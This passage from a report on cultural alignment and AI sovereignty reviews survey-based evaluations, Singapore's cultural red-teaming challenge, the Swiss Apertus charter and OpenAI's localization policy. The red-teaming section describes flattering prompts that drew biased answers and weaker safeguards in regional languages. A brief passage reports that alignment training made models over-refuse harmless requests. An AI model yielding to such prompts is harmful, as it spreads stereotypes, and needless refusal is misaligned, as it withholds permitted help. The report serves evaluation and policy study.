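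This result can be compatible with the improvement Tao and colleagues found for Jordan because the two studies measured different things. Tao and colleagues compressed ten answers into two coordinates on a map. Mistakes in different answers can cancel out, so a model can land in roughly the right region of the map while getting most individual questions wrong. Khan and colleagues compared 180 answers one by one, so every mistake counted.

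One result that depended on format concerned how GPT-4o values human lives. An earlier study made the model choose between saving people in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison for eleven countries. GPT-4o showed preferences between countries when every option favoured one side, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

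They recommend that researchers register the design of such evaluations before seeing any results, as social scientists now often do, and that others then look for ways to make them fail. Both recommendations seem sensible, especially where a government or company has a stake in the result.

### What an average hides

A country divided equally between 1 and 5 on a five-point question has the same average as a country where everybody answers 3. Comparing the whole spread of answers avoids this. One simple measure adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares and halves the total:

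D = ½ · Σ |p_i − q_i|

Here *p_i* is the share of people who choose option *i*, and *q_i* is the share of the model's answers that do. In an invented example, a country's answers split 60/30/10 and a model's split 90/8/2. The first option is the most common in both, so a test that compares only the most common answers would record a perfect match. The gaps are 30, 22 and 8 points, which gives a difference of 0.30. The share of answers other than the first option is 40 percent for the country but only 10 percent for the model, which is three quarters lower.

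*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared distributions of answers, using World Values Survey data and questions in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. It found that a model that is skilled in a language does not necessarily reflect the values of the people who speak it.

*Carefully Considering Culture* measures disagreement directly, using a technique from anthropology called cultural consensus theory. The researchers calculate how strongly each pair of respondents agrees across all the questions, then extract the main pattern in these agreements. Respondents who fit the pattern well get a high "competence" score, which means only that they are close to the majority view, and their answers get more weight in working out the group's consensus answer. The researchers also calculate how much of the total agreement this pattern explains. A high share suggests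 that the group has a single common view, while a low share suggests that it has several or none.

They did this separately for people and for models in twelve areas of life. For each country, ten models answered under six prompts each, giving 60 sets of answers. In the five more ethnically mixed countries, such as Malaysia and Peru, the models' answers agreed with each other more than the people's did in ten of the twelve areas. In the five more homogeneous countries, such as Japan and Greece, this was true in eight. On religion, the models' consensus matched the human one on every question in the mixed countries and on 80 percent in the others, but the models' answers made religious opinion look more uniform than it is.

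The models agreed less than people did on ethical values and on happiness and well-being. The result for happiness and well-being is less surprising because the questions were about how often a family had gone without food, medicine or shelter. Most people in Japan or the Netherlands presumably answer "never", which reflects their circumstances more than their values. Agreement among the models was high on the other topics, but a more varied group might have agreed less, since five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family and could be expected to resemble each other.

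### Better scores with less variety

If a model's score is too low, a developer can train it on survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six small models and data from 14 countries, and recorded what happened to the variety of the answers. They gave the models detailed personas that included sex, age, class and education as well as country. On questions with ordered options, an answer earned partial credit for being close:

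credit = 1 − |a − b| / (n − 1)

where *a* and *b* are the positions of the two answers and *n* is the number of options. On other questions, the two answers had to be identical. *Alignment* is the average credit when one answer comes from the model and the other from the real person it is imitating. *Diversity* is the average shortfall in credit when both answers come from the model, speaking as people from different countries.

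Training raised alignment and reduced diversity in every model. Real people scored 37.9 on diversity, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. Gemma 2 gained about two points of alignment, but its diversity fell from 17.5 to as little as 0.5, so it gave practically the same answers whether it was meant to answer as a Nigerian or a Chinese person.

A question about trusting people of another nationality shows how this can happen. About 54 percent of respondents said they trusted them somewhat, 27 percent not very much and 15 percent not at all. Nearly all the trained models chose "not very much" every time. If the remaining 4 percent trusted them completely, this answer earns an average credit of about 0.74, compared with 0.79 for "somewhat", the majority answer. Under this scoring rule, a model loses little credit for replacing four opinions with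 one, even if most people didn't hold that opinion.

Training also reduced alignment for some of the people it was supposed to represent. For one Nigerian persona, alignment fell in every model family, and in the worst case it dropped from 51.5 to 37.6 while the overall average rose. Zhang and colleagues tested only one kind of training, so other methods may do better. Their models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they had 20 respondents per country. They suggest that training squeezes cultural information into a narrow part of the network, but they present this as an interpretation, not a proven cause.

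### Testing what a model knows and writes

A model's survey answers may reveal little about how it behaves when it isn't asked about its values. Some researchers therefore test factual knowledge, where answers can at least be marked right or wrong. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that surveys miss what a group regards as its own culture. They also fault most knowledge tests for naming the country in the question. Real users leave the country out; a person in Lisbon, for example, asks when the republican revolution took place without adding "in Portugal".

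One test consists of 327 questions in European Portuguese that do not say which country they are about. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36 percent correctly, and 78 percent when instructed to assume a Portuguese context. The same instruction made almost no difference on a conventional test, because its questions already indicated the country. Most of the model's errors on the first test therefore came from failing to identify the country the user meant, rather than from a lack of knowledge. The first score is low partly because the question writers were encouraged to find questions that ChatGPT and similar systems got wrong, but this does not explain the 42-point rise as easily.

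Scoring free text is closer to real use, but the answers need a judge. In *AlignCultura* (2026), Kashyap, Dras and Naseem built a set of 1,500 English prompts arranged by UNESCO's categories of culture, and used other AI models to judge whether answers were helpful, harmless and honest. In their example, a user asks whether alcohol should be served at all family gatherings. The approved answer explains that practices vary and recommends considering people's religious and personal preferences. A model could give this tactful answer to every user in the world, so a high score shows politeness about culture in general more than a fit with any particular culture.

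Models' advice can also change with the language of the prompt. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged the same case of depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, in English than in Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar difference among people. If alignment means mirroring such differences, this counts as good alignment. A doctor might count it as undertreatment of Chinese speakers, and we can't tell which view is right from the measurement alone.

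### Singapore's red-teaming exercise

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the most ambitious cultural red-teaming exercise in Asia. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, organised it with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. The first round brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine countries, including China, India, Indonesia and Japan. An online round followed with 308 participants. The two rounds covered ten languages, including English.

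The specialists first decided which stereotypes mattered most in their own countries. Five of the nine lists included gender, and India's included caste. The specialists then talked to four models as ordinary users would, without trying to trick them, and flagged biased answers. The models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which was built in Singapore for South-East Asian languages. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers the specialists flagged in person.

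Flattering questions were especially effective at eliciting biased answers. Models gave such answers when asked which South Korean province has the prettiest people or which Chinese city is the richest, but might not have if asked about the ugliest or poorest. A single prompt was enough in 86 percent of the accepted cases. This figure probably overstates how easy it was to elicit bias, because the scoring system encouraged participants to use single prompts, which are easier to turn into automatic tests.

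In the best-known result, prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4 percent of the accepted cases and English prompts for 30.6 percent. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English, which is plausible and fits what Samway and colleagues found about human rights. But these figures are shares of the failures, not failure rates. For example, if testers had tried 700 prompts in Thai and 300 in English, and half of each had produced a biased answer, Thai would account for 70 percent of the failures even though the model failed equally often in both languages. IMDA notes that the testers' command of each language influenced the result, and calls its findings indicative.

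The annotators' threshold for harm was also meant to reflect each country's expectations. This is a strength in a test of cultural fit, and one that few survey studies share. But it also means that one country may show more failures because its annotators were stricter.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom have since led a joint exercise to improve testing across languages, described in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. The 2026 edition of the challenge included experts from 14 countries, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, which quotes IMDA's warning that safeguards that look robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages or regional slang.

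### What a regulator could certify

China already has official banks of questions for tests of this kind, and Russia plans its own checks. Such tests can support narrow claims better than broad ones.

A regulator could certify that a particular version of a model, with a particular system prompt, gave answers within a stated distance of a national survey's results when asked specified questions in Vietnamese in specified formats. It could also certify factual knowledge, such as whether a chatbot gives the right emergency number when the user doesn't mention the country. Finally, it could compare safeguards across languages, if testers used matching prompts in each language and counted the attempts as well as the failures. This last test seems the most useful because it requires agreement only on a list of harms, not on what a nation's culture is.

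None of this would justify certifying that a model "is aligned with Vietnamese culture". The ten-question map covers a small part of any culture, and Khan and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a model that scores well on some topics to score well on others. A regulator cannot learn from a national average how the model treats a minority, and training towards that average can make the treatment worse. The distances have no natural pass mark. A distance of 0.8 is better than 2.0, but nobody has shown that users in a country notice the difference, or at what distance a model starts to give them bad advice.

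A legal threshold would also change how developers behave. Eren and colleagues brought Llama 4 from 2.82 down to 0.82 with only an automatic search over prompts, and a company that could lose a market would do at least as much. Developers can tune their models to published questions, which is why Branco and colleagues keep their test off the open web, but if a regulator keeps its questions secret, developers may not know what the law requires of them. The regulator could also abuse its control over the test's format, since removing a neutral option or reversing a scale can be enough to make a foreign model look bad. Fixing and publishing the format in advance would limit this, even if the questions stay secret.

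Two of the survey's ten questions ask whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. In a country where most respondents say homosexuality is never justifiable, a model improves its score by giving the same answer. GPT-3.5 refused to answer that question as a Libyan, so Tao and colleagues had to leave Libya out of that model's results with cultural prompting. A regulator who adopted the score would have to decide whether such a refusal should count as a failure, and could not do so from the survey data.

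## How a model is fitted to a local culture, and what developers refuse to change

To fit a model better to a culture, a developer can change the text it learns from, the examples and ratings used in its post-training, the written principles behind those ratings, or the instructions that accompany each question. Changing the text is by far the most expensive option. New instructions cost almost nothing, but anyone who runs the model can change them back.

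### How much culture the training data contain

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from public datasets for cultural content, such as festivals, rules of etiquette, political preferences and stereotypes. The model found such content in 65 percent of items in a collection of web text for pre-training, 12 percent in a set of instructions for supervised fine-tuning, 18 percent in a set of prompts with rated answers, and less than 1 percent in a set of reasoning problems.

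Subject matter explains much of the drop. Mathematics made up 42 percent of the labelled instructions and 89 percent of the reasoning problems, and mathematics questions rarely concern a particular country. Sahu and colleagues suspect that a model loses some of its cultural knowledge when it trains on such material, but they did not measure this.

The gap between 65 and 12 percent is probably exaggerated. The labelling covered whole web documents but only the user's side of the post-training data, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural. Human annotators also agreed only weakly about what counted as cultural. These problems less easily explain the near absence of culture from the reasoning data.

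Adding languages does not fix the problem by itself. It brought more places into the data but did not raise the share of texts that were cultural, and one country often dominates the texts in a language. Among the German web texts that were cultural and concerned an identifiable place, 63 percent were about Germany and 6 percent about Switzerland, so a Swiss developer who adds more German text will get cultural material mostly about Germany. In Portuguese, 74 percent were about Brazil and 11 percent about Portugal. This may be one reason the model that Branco and colleagues tested did not assume that a question in European Portuguese was about Portugal.

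### SEA-LION, a regional model on a foreign base

Few countries can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most regional projects build on an existing one. The best-known Asian example is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), which Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) described in *SEA-LION*. AI Singapore, based at the National University of Singapore, develops it for 13 languages of the region as part of a S$70 million national programme.

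The team takes a foreign model and continues its pre-training on regional text. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), earlier versions used Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Gemma version was trained on about 500 billion more tokens in 11 languages. The September 2026 version uses Nemotron 3, from the American chip maker NVIDIA.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how the team adapted two sizes of Nemotron, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The extra training text included instructions in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese, translations between English and the regional languages, and a good deal of code and mathematics to preserve the model's existing skills. In post-training, the model generated its own answers and learned from a stronger model's preferences at each token. This passes on ability efficiently,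 but it may also pass on the stronger model's outlook.

On tests in seven South-East Asian languages, the smaller model's score rose from 46.1 to 51.6 and the larger model's from 49.3 to 63.4. The larger model gained more although it was trained on only 33.5 billion tokens of extra text, compared with 150 billion for the smaller one, so the amount of regional text cannot fully explain the gains. The tests also combine cultural questions with reasoning, language skills and following instructions. The 14-point gain therefore shows that the larger model is more useful to Burmese speakers, but it does not measure how much closer the model's judgments are to theirs.

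The team kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a Khmer user can fit in roughly a fifth as much text, and the model also learns less from each Khmer document. Replacing the tokenizer would have meant changing the parts of the network that read and produce tokens. The extra text also contained no dedicated Filipino material, so any improvement in Filipino had to come from what the model learned in other languages. More money for data would fix the lack of Filipino material but not the tokenizer problem.

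### Post-training on local examples

Post-training needs much less data, and its results depend heavily on the data used. Sahu and colleagues further trained a finished multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters on 475,000 instructions with cultural labels. Its score on a test of social norms rose by 0.2 points, but its scores fell by 0.8 points on everyday cultural knowledge and 5 points on mathematics.

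This is a poor result, but the dataset had little local content. The developers had made it by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, so a Thai example was usually an English speaker's question in Thai. Sahu and colleagues note that earlier studies did better with examples that people had selected for their cultural content.

They had more success when they kept all the data and labelled it. A question about a wedding in India, for example, would carry tags for its cultural type, subject and country. The tags appeared after the prompt and again before the answer, and the researchers removed many of them at random so that the model would not depend on them. Compared with the same training without tags, scores rose by 8 points on social norms and 6 on a test of bias, with no loss in mathematics. Everyday cultural knowledge still fell by a point. The tags seem to have helped the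 model use what was already in the data, though this was one small model, and it started from an earlier stage of training than the one in the first experiment.

Kashyap and colleagues provide the clearest figures in favour of cultural fine-tuning. They compared two culturally fine-tuned models, CultureLLM and CulturePark, with general models on their set of English prompts about culture. Their combined score adds the percentages for helpfulness and honesty, subtracts the percentage of unsafe answers and divides by three. CulturePark scored 49.1, CultureLLM 48.1 and the general model Qwen3-8B 43.5.

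They also found at least one cultural error in 36.4 percent of CulturePark's answers and 54.9 percent of Qwen's. The errors included stereotypes, answers too cautious to be specific, and norms from one culture applied in another. CulturePark's most common remaining error was treating a varied culture as uniform, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that training on survey answers flattens differences.

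A larger general model may achieve the same without cultural fine-tuning. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, had a combined score of 50.3, slightly above CulturePark's. Automated judges produced all these scores, so small differences mean little. But a government that pays for cultural fine-tuning should at least compare the result with the best general model available.

Local examples work best when the target is narrow. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes extra post-training of a Swiss model on varieties of Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. Bilingual raters, who did not know which model had written each translation, scored its translations from German into the Sursilvan variety at 77 out of 100, up from 52 for the previous version. Two other European models scored 3.5 and 0. Translations into Bernese German stayed at about 34. The raters came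 from the developers' own circle, but no plausible bias would explain a gap as large as the Romansh one.

### Apertus and its charter

That Swiss model, Apertus, is the most thoroughly documented attempt to put a country's values into writing and train a model on them. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and first released it in September 2025. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and published the data, code and weights. According to CSCS (2026), the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads and continuing weaknesses on key tasks.

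Training from scratch gave the Swiss team control over everything, including the tokenizer, but took a very different amount of computing from Singapore's approach. Schlag (2026), who co-leads the Swiss project, reports in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that training the larger model took 4,096 chips for three months. The table compares this in chip-hours with later stages that needed less computing, although the chips are similar rather than identical.

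| Stage | Chips | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, training from scratch | up to 4,096 | about 3 months | up to 9 million |
| SEA-LION-v4.8 120B, continued pre-training | 32 | 187 hours | 6,000 |
| SEA-LION-v4.8 30B, continued pre-training | 32 | 114 hours | 3,700 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, training on the charter | 128 | 2 hours | 260 |

Singapore's figures exclude what NVIDIA spent on the base model, but nearly any university could afford the charter stage.

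The developers wrote the charter themselves. Their first technical report, *Apertus* (2025), lists the Swiss constitutional values they drew on, such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. The charter has eleven articles of a few clauses each. Some, such as those on clear writing and preventing harm, could appear in any AI company's rules, while the article on collective decision-making is more recognisably Swiss.

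The developers then surveyed 163 Swiss residents and used the answers of the 88 percent who passed an attention check. Each respondent read the charter's articles one by one and said how far a chatbot should follow them. Average agreement was 97.3 percent without neutral answers and about 91 percent with them. The developers concluded that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

The survey supports only the weaker conclusion that hardly anyone in the sample objected to the charter. It had no comparison group from another country, and people in Argentina would probably also want a chatbot to use verified facts. Respondents judged the articles without having to choose between principles. When a second task made them rank the articles by importance, verified facts and sound reasoning came first, while collective decision-making came near the bottom. Respondents took no part in writing the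 charter. The team planned to open it to wider participation, but Schlag's slides from May 2026 still describe it as the developers' "current view" of how AI models ought to behave.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a project in which developers turned statements from the public into principles for a model and dropped the statements on which groups of participants disagreed. One discarded statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Hofstede's surveys use this same contrast to tell cultures apart. A charter that includes only what everyone accepts will tend to lose the parts that make a culture distinctive. The Swiss charter may have received high approval because it, too, included only what everyone accepts.

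### What the charter does to the model

For the first version, the developers used the charter only on controversial topics. They gave the full text to Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, and had it rate possible answers from 1 to 9. Instead of taking the single number it chose, they computed an average weighted by the probability of each number:

score = 1·*p*(1) + 2·*p*(2) + … + 9·*p*(9)

The developers then had the same model compare the five best answers in pairs. In training, an answer's reward was the share of ten reference answers that it matched or beat. No human raters took part directly, so a Chinese model's scores determined what counted as faithful to a Swiss text. The developers tested those scores on answers that they had used the same model to make worse, so the test was not independent.

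Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, uses a different method, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) now calls the text the Apertus Charter. The model answers one of 8,354 prompts on sensitive subjects, and another Qwen model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on improving it. The developers add this advice to the prompt and compute how probable each token of the original answer becomes. They then train the model towards those probabilities without showing it the advice, so that it learns to answer as if it had received the advice.

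The charter stage raised the smaller model's score for agreement with the charter by 9.9 points. The stage before it, which trained the model only to give answers that the Qwen judge found more helpful, had raised the score by 22.5. The comparison is a little unfair to the charter stage, which was deliberately short and came second. Still, if general helpfulness accounts for most of the gain, the charter probably describes the qualities of any good chatbot more than anything specifically Swiss.

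Xu and colleagues released the larger model without the new charter stage because its performance in mathematics had dropped in trials. They later traced the drop to an inconsistent tokenizer setting, but after they corrected it, the charter score rose by only 2.4. The smaller model followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers, but this lowered its performance in mathematics by about 3 percent, so they kept the Qwen judge. In both cases they gave up some agreement with the charter to protect mathematical performance. The alignment stages also made both models refuse many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

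Values training adds little local knowledge. On questions about Switzerland, the smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 64.6 percent, while Qwen3.5 9B, a Chinese model of similar size, scored 67.9 percent. A Swiss user who wants facts about the cantons may do just as well with the Chinese model.

The strongest argument for a charter is that people can read it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the hidden choices of paid raters. A Swiss voter who dislikes Article 7 can cite it, whereas a million ratings contain no written rule to cite. But the voter also needs to know how much the charter affects the model, and can find this out for Apertus only because its developers published their tests.

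### Instructions at the time of use

The easiest method is to put cultural instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator adds to every conversation. The recommended prompt for the first Apertus includes a summary of the charter. An instruction to assume a Portuguese context more than doubled Gemini's score on Branco and colleagues' questions without further training.

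The instruction only works if somebody knows which culture to name. It also can't supply facts the model never learned, and Khan and colleagues' results suggest that its effect on values may depend on how the question is worded. Researchers have also tried adding numerical vectors for a particular culture to the model's internal computations as it answers. Sahu and colleagues point out that such vectors are only as good as the data behind them, so the same shortage of local material limits this method.

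### What OpenAI allows a country to change

A government without its own model can ask a foreign company to adapt one. OpenAI began offering this in May 2025 through OpenAI for Countries, which included a version of ChatGPT for each country's citizens, "localized in their language and for their culture" (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would help pay for domestic data centres and for the company's wider Stargate project.

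OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) sets out the limits on local adaptation. The only pilot it names is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. This is an easy case because the curriculum is written down and teachers can see whether the chatbot follows it.

OpenAI applies some limits to every use of its models. It rules out helping with severe harms such as terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance, and prohibits uses that manipulate people, exclude groups or erode participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting users' privacy.

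OpenAI makes a second group of promises about its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. A localized version may differ in wording and tone, but not in "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must show the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. The answer must also identify anything OpenAI adds. Users should always have access to trustworthy information relevant to their safety.

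The difference between the two groups matters because the policy, as written, does not apply the rule about facts to a chatbot that a ministry or local company builds on an OpenAI model. The general limits would still forbid using that chatbot for persecution, but they don't clearly forbid a one-sided account of the country's last war.

The rule about facts also leaves most questions of cultural alignment open. OpenAI says that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", but it mentions only language and tone as things that localization may change. Suppose an Indian woman asks whether to accept a marriage her parents have arranged. A localized model could adjust its tone by using gentler words and the right forms of address. It could also give more weight to her parents' wishes, which would change the advice without changing any fact. It is unclear whether the policy allows this.

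History lessons are harder still. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while the Russian government says Estonia joined voluntarily. Under OpenAI's rule, its versions for the two countries should present the same facts in the same balance. OpenAI would then have to choose that balance, and one of the two governments would regard its choice as foreign interference.

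### The reported plan for the Emirates

eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site Semafor, describes a more ambitious adaptation. OpenAI was working with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would speak the local dialect and restrict content in line with Emirati law and values. One person involved said that a key aim was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's".

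OpenAI's policy clearly allows the dialect, and it allows legal restrictions if the user is told about them. A political line favouring the monarchy would be hard to reconcile with the rule on the balance of facts if OpenAI provided the chatbot itself, but that rule might not apply if G42 provided it as a separate product.

The promise to mark omissions would also be hard to keep, because the plan was to adapt the model through post-training. When a filter blocks an answer about whether the country should become a republic, the company can replace it with a notice. A retrained model might instead write about the benefits of stability. That answer would differ from the global model's, but nothing would have been cut from it, so the company would have no omission to mark.

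The account is second-hand, and the claim about politics comes from one unnamed person. It describes a plan and does not show that OpenAI released such a version. OpenAI did have reasons to please its partner, since an investment firm backed by G42 had bought shares in the company, and a large data centre for the Stargate project was under construction in the Emirates. These ties created a conflict of interest, but they are not evidence that OpenAI gave way to it.

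According to the same account, OpenAI intended to keep the global ChatGPT available in the country, changing it only where the law restricts content. Outsiders could then easily compare the two versions by asking both the same political questions in the same language and checking which facts each one includes.

### A norm that its author can rewrite

OpenAI's policy is a soft norm. It does not limit the laws that states such as the Emirates or Estonia can pass. OpenAI wrote and interprets the policy, and it continues to revise the Model Spec, on which the policy is based. No outside body decides whether an adapted version of the model has changed the balance of facts.

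Yet the policy can have more practical effect than many government guidelines. A ministry has to persuade companies to follow its guidelines, whereas OpenAI controls the model and can apply its own rule to every user within days. The policy also works like a condition of sale for countries that rely on OpenAI, since a government that wants ChatGPT to deny a documented massacre has to find another supplier or build its own model. Schlag, arguing for a Swiss model, writes that whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals.

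A government can make the promises firmer by writing them into a contract. If Estonia did this with the rule about facts, OpenAI could still rewrite its policy for everyone else but would be bound to keep the old rule for Estonia until the contract ended. The Emirates could instead use a contract to secure the political line that the policy seems to forbid. Ordinary users would have little say in either contract and might never see it.

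The Swiss charter has the opposite weakness. Revising it does not change the copies of Apertus that people have already downloaded, and anyone with modest computing power can train the charter's values out of a copy. But a government that doubts whether the model follows the charter can examine the weights and repeat the tests, while with ChatGPT it can only ask questions and compare the answers.

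## What AI sovereignty claims about culture

Governments that would rather inspect a model's weights than trust a foreign company's policy usually say they want AI sovereignty, but the term has other meanings too. In *Sovereign remedies*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, Ray (2025) found that some governments use it to mean preserving their culture or values, and others to mean protecting citizens' data, economic growth or national security. Some want AI companies to have a physical presence in the country so that somebody can hold them to account. These goals require very different amounts of local technology. For example, a company can open an office with a responsible manager without using any local chips.

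### Competing definitions

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution and the Brussels think tank CEPS, defines AI sovereignty as "a spectrum of strategies" for increasing a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI. It rejects self-sufficiency as the standard because AI depends on minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people, and almost no country has them all. It instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies and spreads the risky ones across several suppliers and partners. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both think tanks and would benefit if governments kept buying abroad. Brookings says donations did not influence the findings.

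Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but is more critical of the term "AI sovereignty" itself. It distinguishes a "harder" meaning, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some control over the foreign technology it depends on. Most countries cannot afford the harder version, and the softer one may give them a false sense of security because the seller keeps its leverage. Chile and Taiwan are paying for home-grown open models to gain cultural autonomy, while France and Brazil are strengthening their regulators, and all four call their approach AI sovereignty. Stanford HAI therefore wants governments to say why they want to reduce a dependency, and at which layer of the technology.

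These definitions give culture different weight. Tanner and colleagues treat it as one of four motives, so a country could be sovereign without pursuing it. Ray makes value alignment one of four components of sovereign AI, along with legality, economic competitiveness and national security. A country whose models all reflected foreign values would therefore fall short, even if it owned every data centre. But Ray means political and constitutional values, which are narrower than culture and can conflict with it. For example, a constitution may guarantee religious equality in a country where most people think landlords should be allowed to turn away tenants of a certain faith.

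Sellers of AI define sovereignty their own way. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, who told governments in February 2026 that they could have sovereign AI now by adopting the best American technology. He defined it as infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control". This definition covers where these are and who runs them, but not whose values the models express. Russian officials, by contrast, use "sovereign model" for a legal status.

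### Local machines with foreign values

A country can control its AI technology without having models that fit its culture, and vice versa, but developers often treat the two as a single goal. *Typhoon-S* (2026), which takes Thai as its example, defines a "sovereign setting" as one in which developers control the weights, data and training methods and also fit the model to regional and cultural requirements.

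Lee (2026), a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, wrote *A Canadian Cloud Is Not Enough* in response to Canada's new national strategy, *AI for All*. Lee imagines an AI assistant that helps Canadians use public services. It runs on Canadian-controlled machines, obeys Canadian privacy rules and keeps its data in the country, but it regularly misunderstands Quebec French and gives poor answers to Indigenous, immigrant and rural users. Lee thinks this assistant would be sovereign "only in the narrowest sense".

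The example is invented, and one could object that an assistant which misunderstands French is just a bad product. Lee's better argument is that Canadians have some control over the assistant's cultural fit if they can test it, publish its failures and have them fixed, but not if they have to wait for a foreign developer to pay attention to Quebec, even if the servers are in Canada. Lee proposes a shared Canadian centre for testing models across provinces, generations, languages and origins, and doesn't want a single set of "Canadian values" built into AI, because Canadians differ in all these ways.

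China provides a real example of home-built models with foreign values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two questionnaires. The first had 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, with human answers from about 500 people in each country. The second had 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, with human answers from more than 2,000 people in each country.

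They put each set of ratings on a common scale, so that a tendency to give high marks overall would not count, and measured how closely a person's ratings *h* matched a model's ratings *m*:

similarity = (*h* · *m*) / (|*h*| |*m*|)

The result is 1 when the person and the model give every item the same relative emphasis, and 0 when their ratings are unrelated. All twenty models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the gap averaged about 0.30 and was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese-made models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese narrowed the gap only slightly. Like the Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

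The questionnaire on moral concerns is weaker evidence because it does not separate the two populations well. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues speculate that the causes may include English training text, training on the output of American models, and a standard of harmlessness that matches American concerns.

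*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. It used statements from real debates and machine-generated labels for Hofstede's cultural dimensions, whereas Haslett and colleagues compared models' and people's answers to the same questions. Neither study clearly settles the matter for all topics, but the survey results show that a country can own the company, the model and the data centre without getting a model that answers as its people do.

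### Local models and local knowledge

A model built in a country may not answer questions about that country better than a foreign model does. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from a model developed in or for each region with the percentage from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

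| Language | Regional model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Mistral 123B (France) | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Chinese | Qwen2 72B (China) | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (South Korea) | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Thai | Typhoon 8B (Thailand) | 45.8 | 72.7 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 8B (Sweden) | 61.4 | 95.1 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the Thai and Swedish ones are small, so part of the gap comes from differences in money and computing power. A fairer comparison for those two is Meta's Llama 3 8B, the model their developers adapted. It scored 47.1 in Thai and 62.4 in Norwegian, slightly better than either adaptation.

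Native speakers rated the adapted Thai model's answers 3 out of 5 for fluency, up from 1 for the original Llama, but 3 for cultural fit, down from 3.5. Chae and colleagues had only 15 raters for six languages, so these scores are rough, but they suggest that a developer can make a foreign model more fluent in a language without adding much knowledge of its speakers' culture.

Developers continue to adapt foreign models, and the results may be better now. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super adapted to support Welsh, which the original did not. The report defines a sovereign model as one "developed or adapted under national oversight", so a model with an American base can qualify. SEA-LION's gains in South-East Asian languages show that adapting a foreign model can make it considerably more useful.

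### Why states want a say over culture

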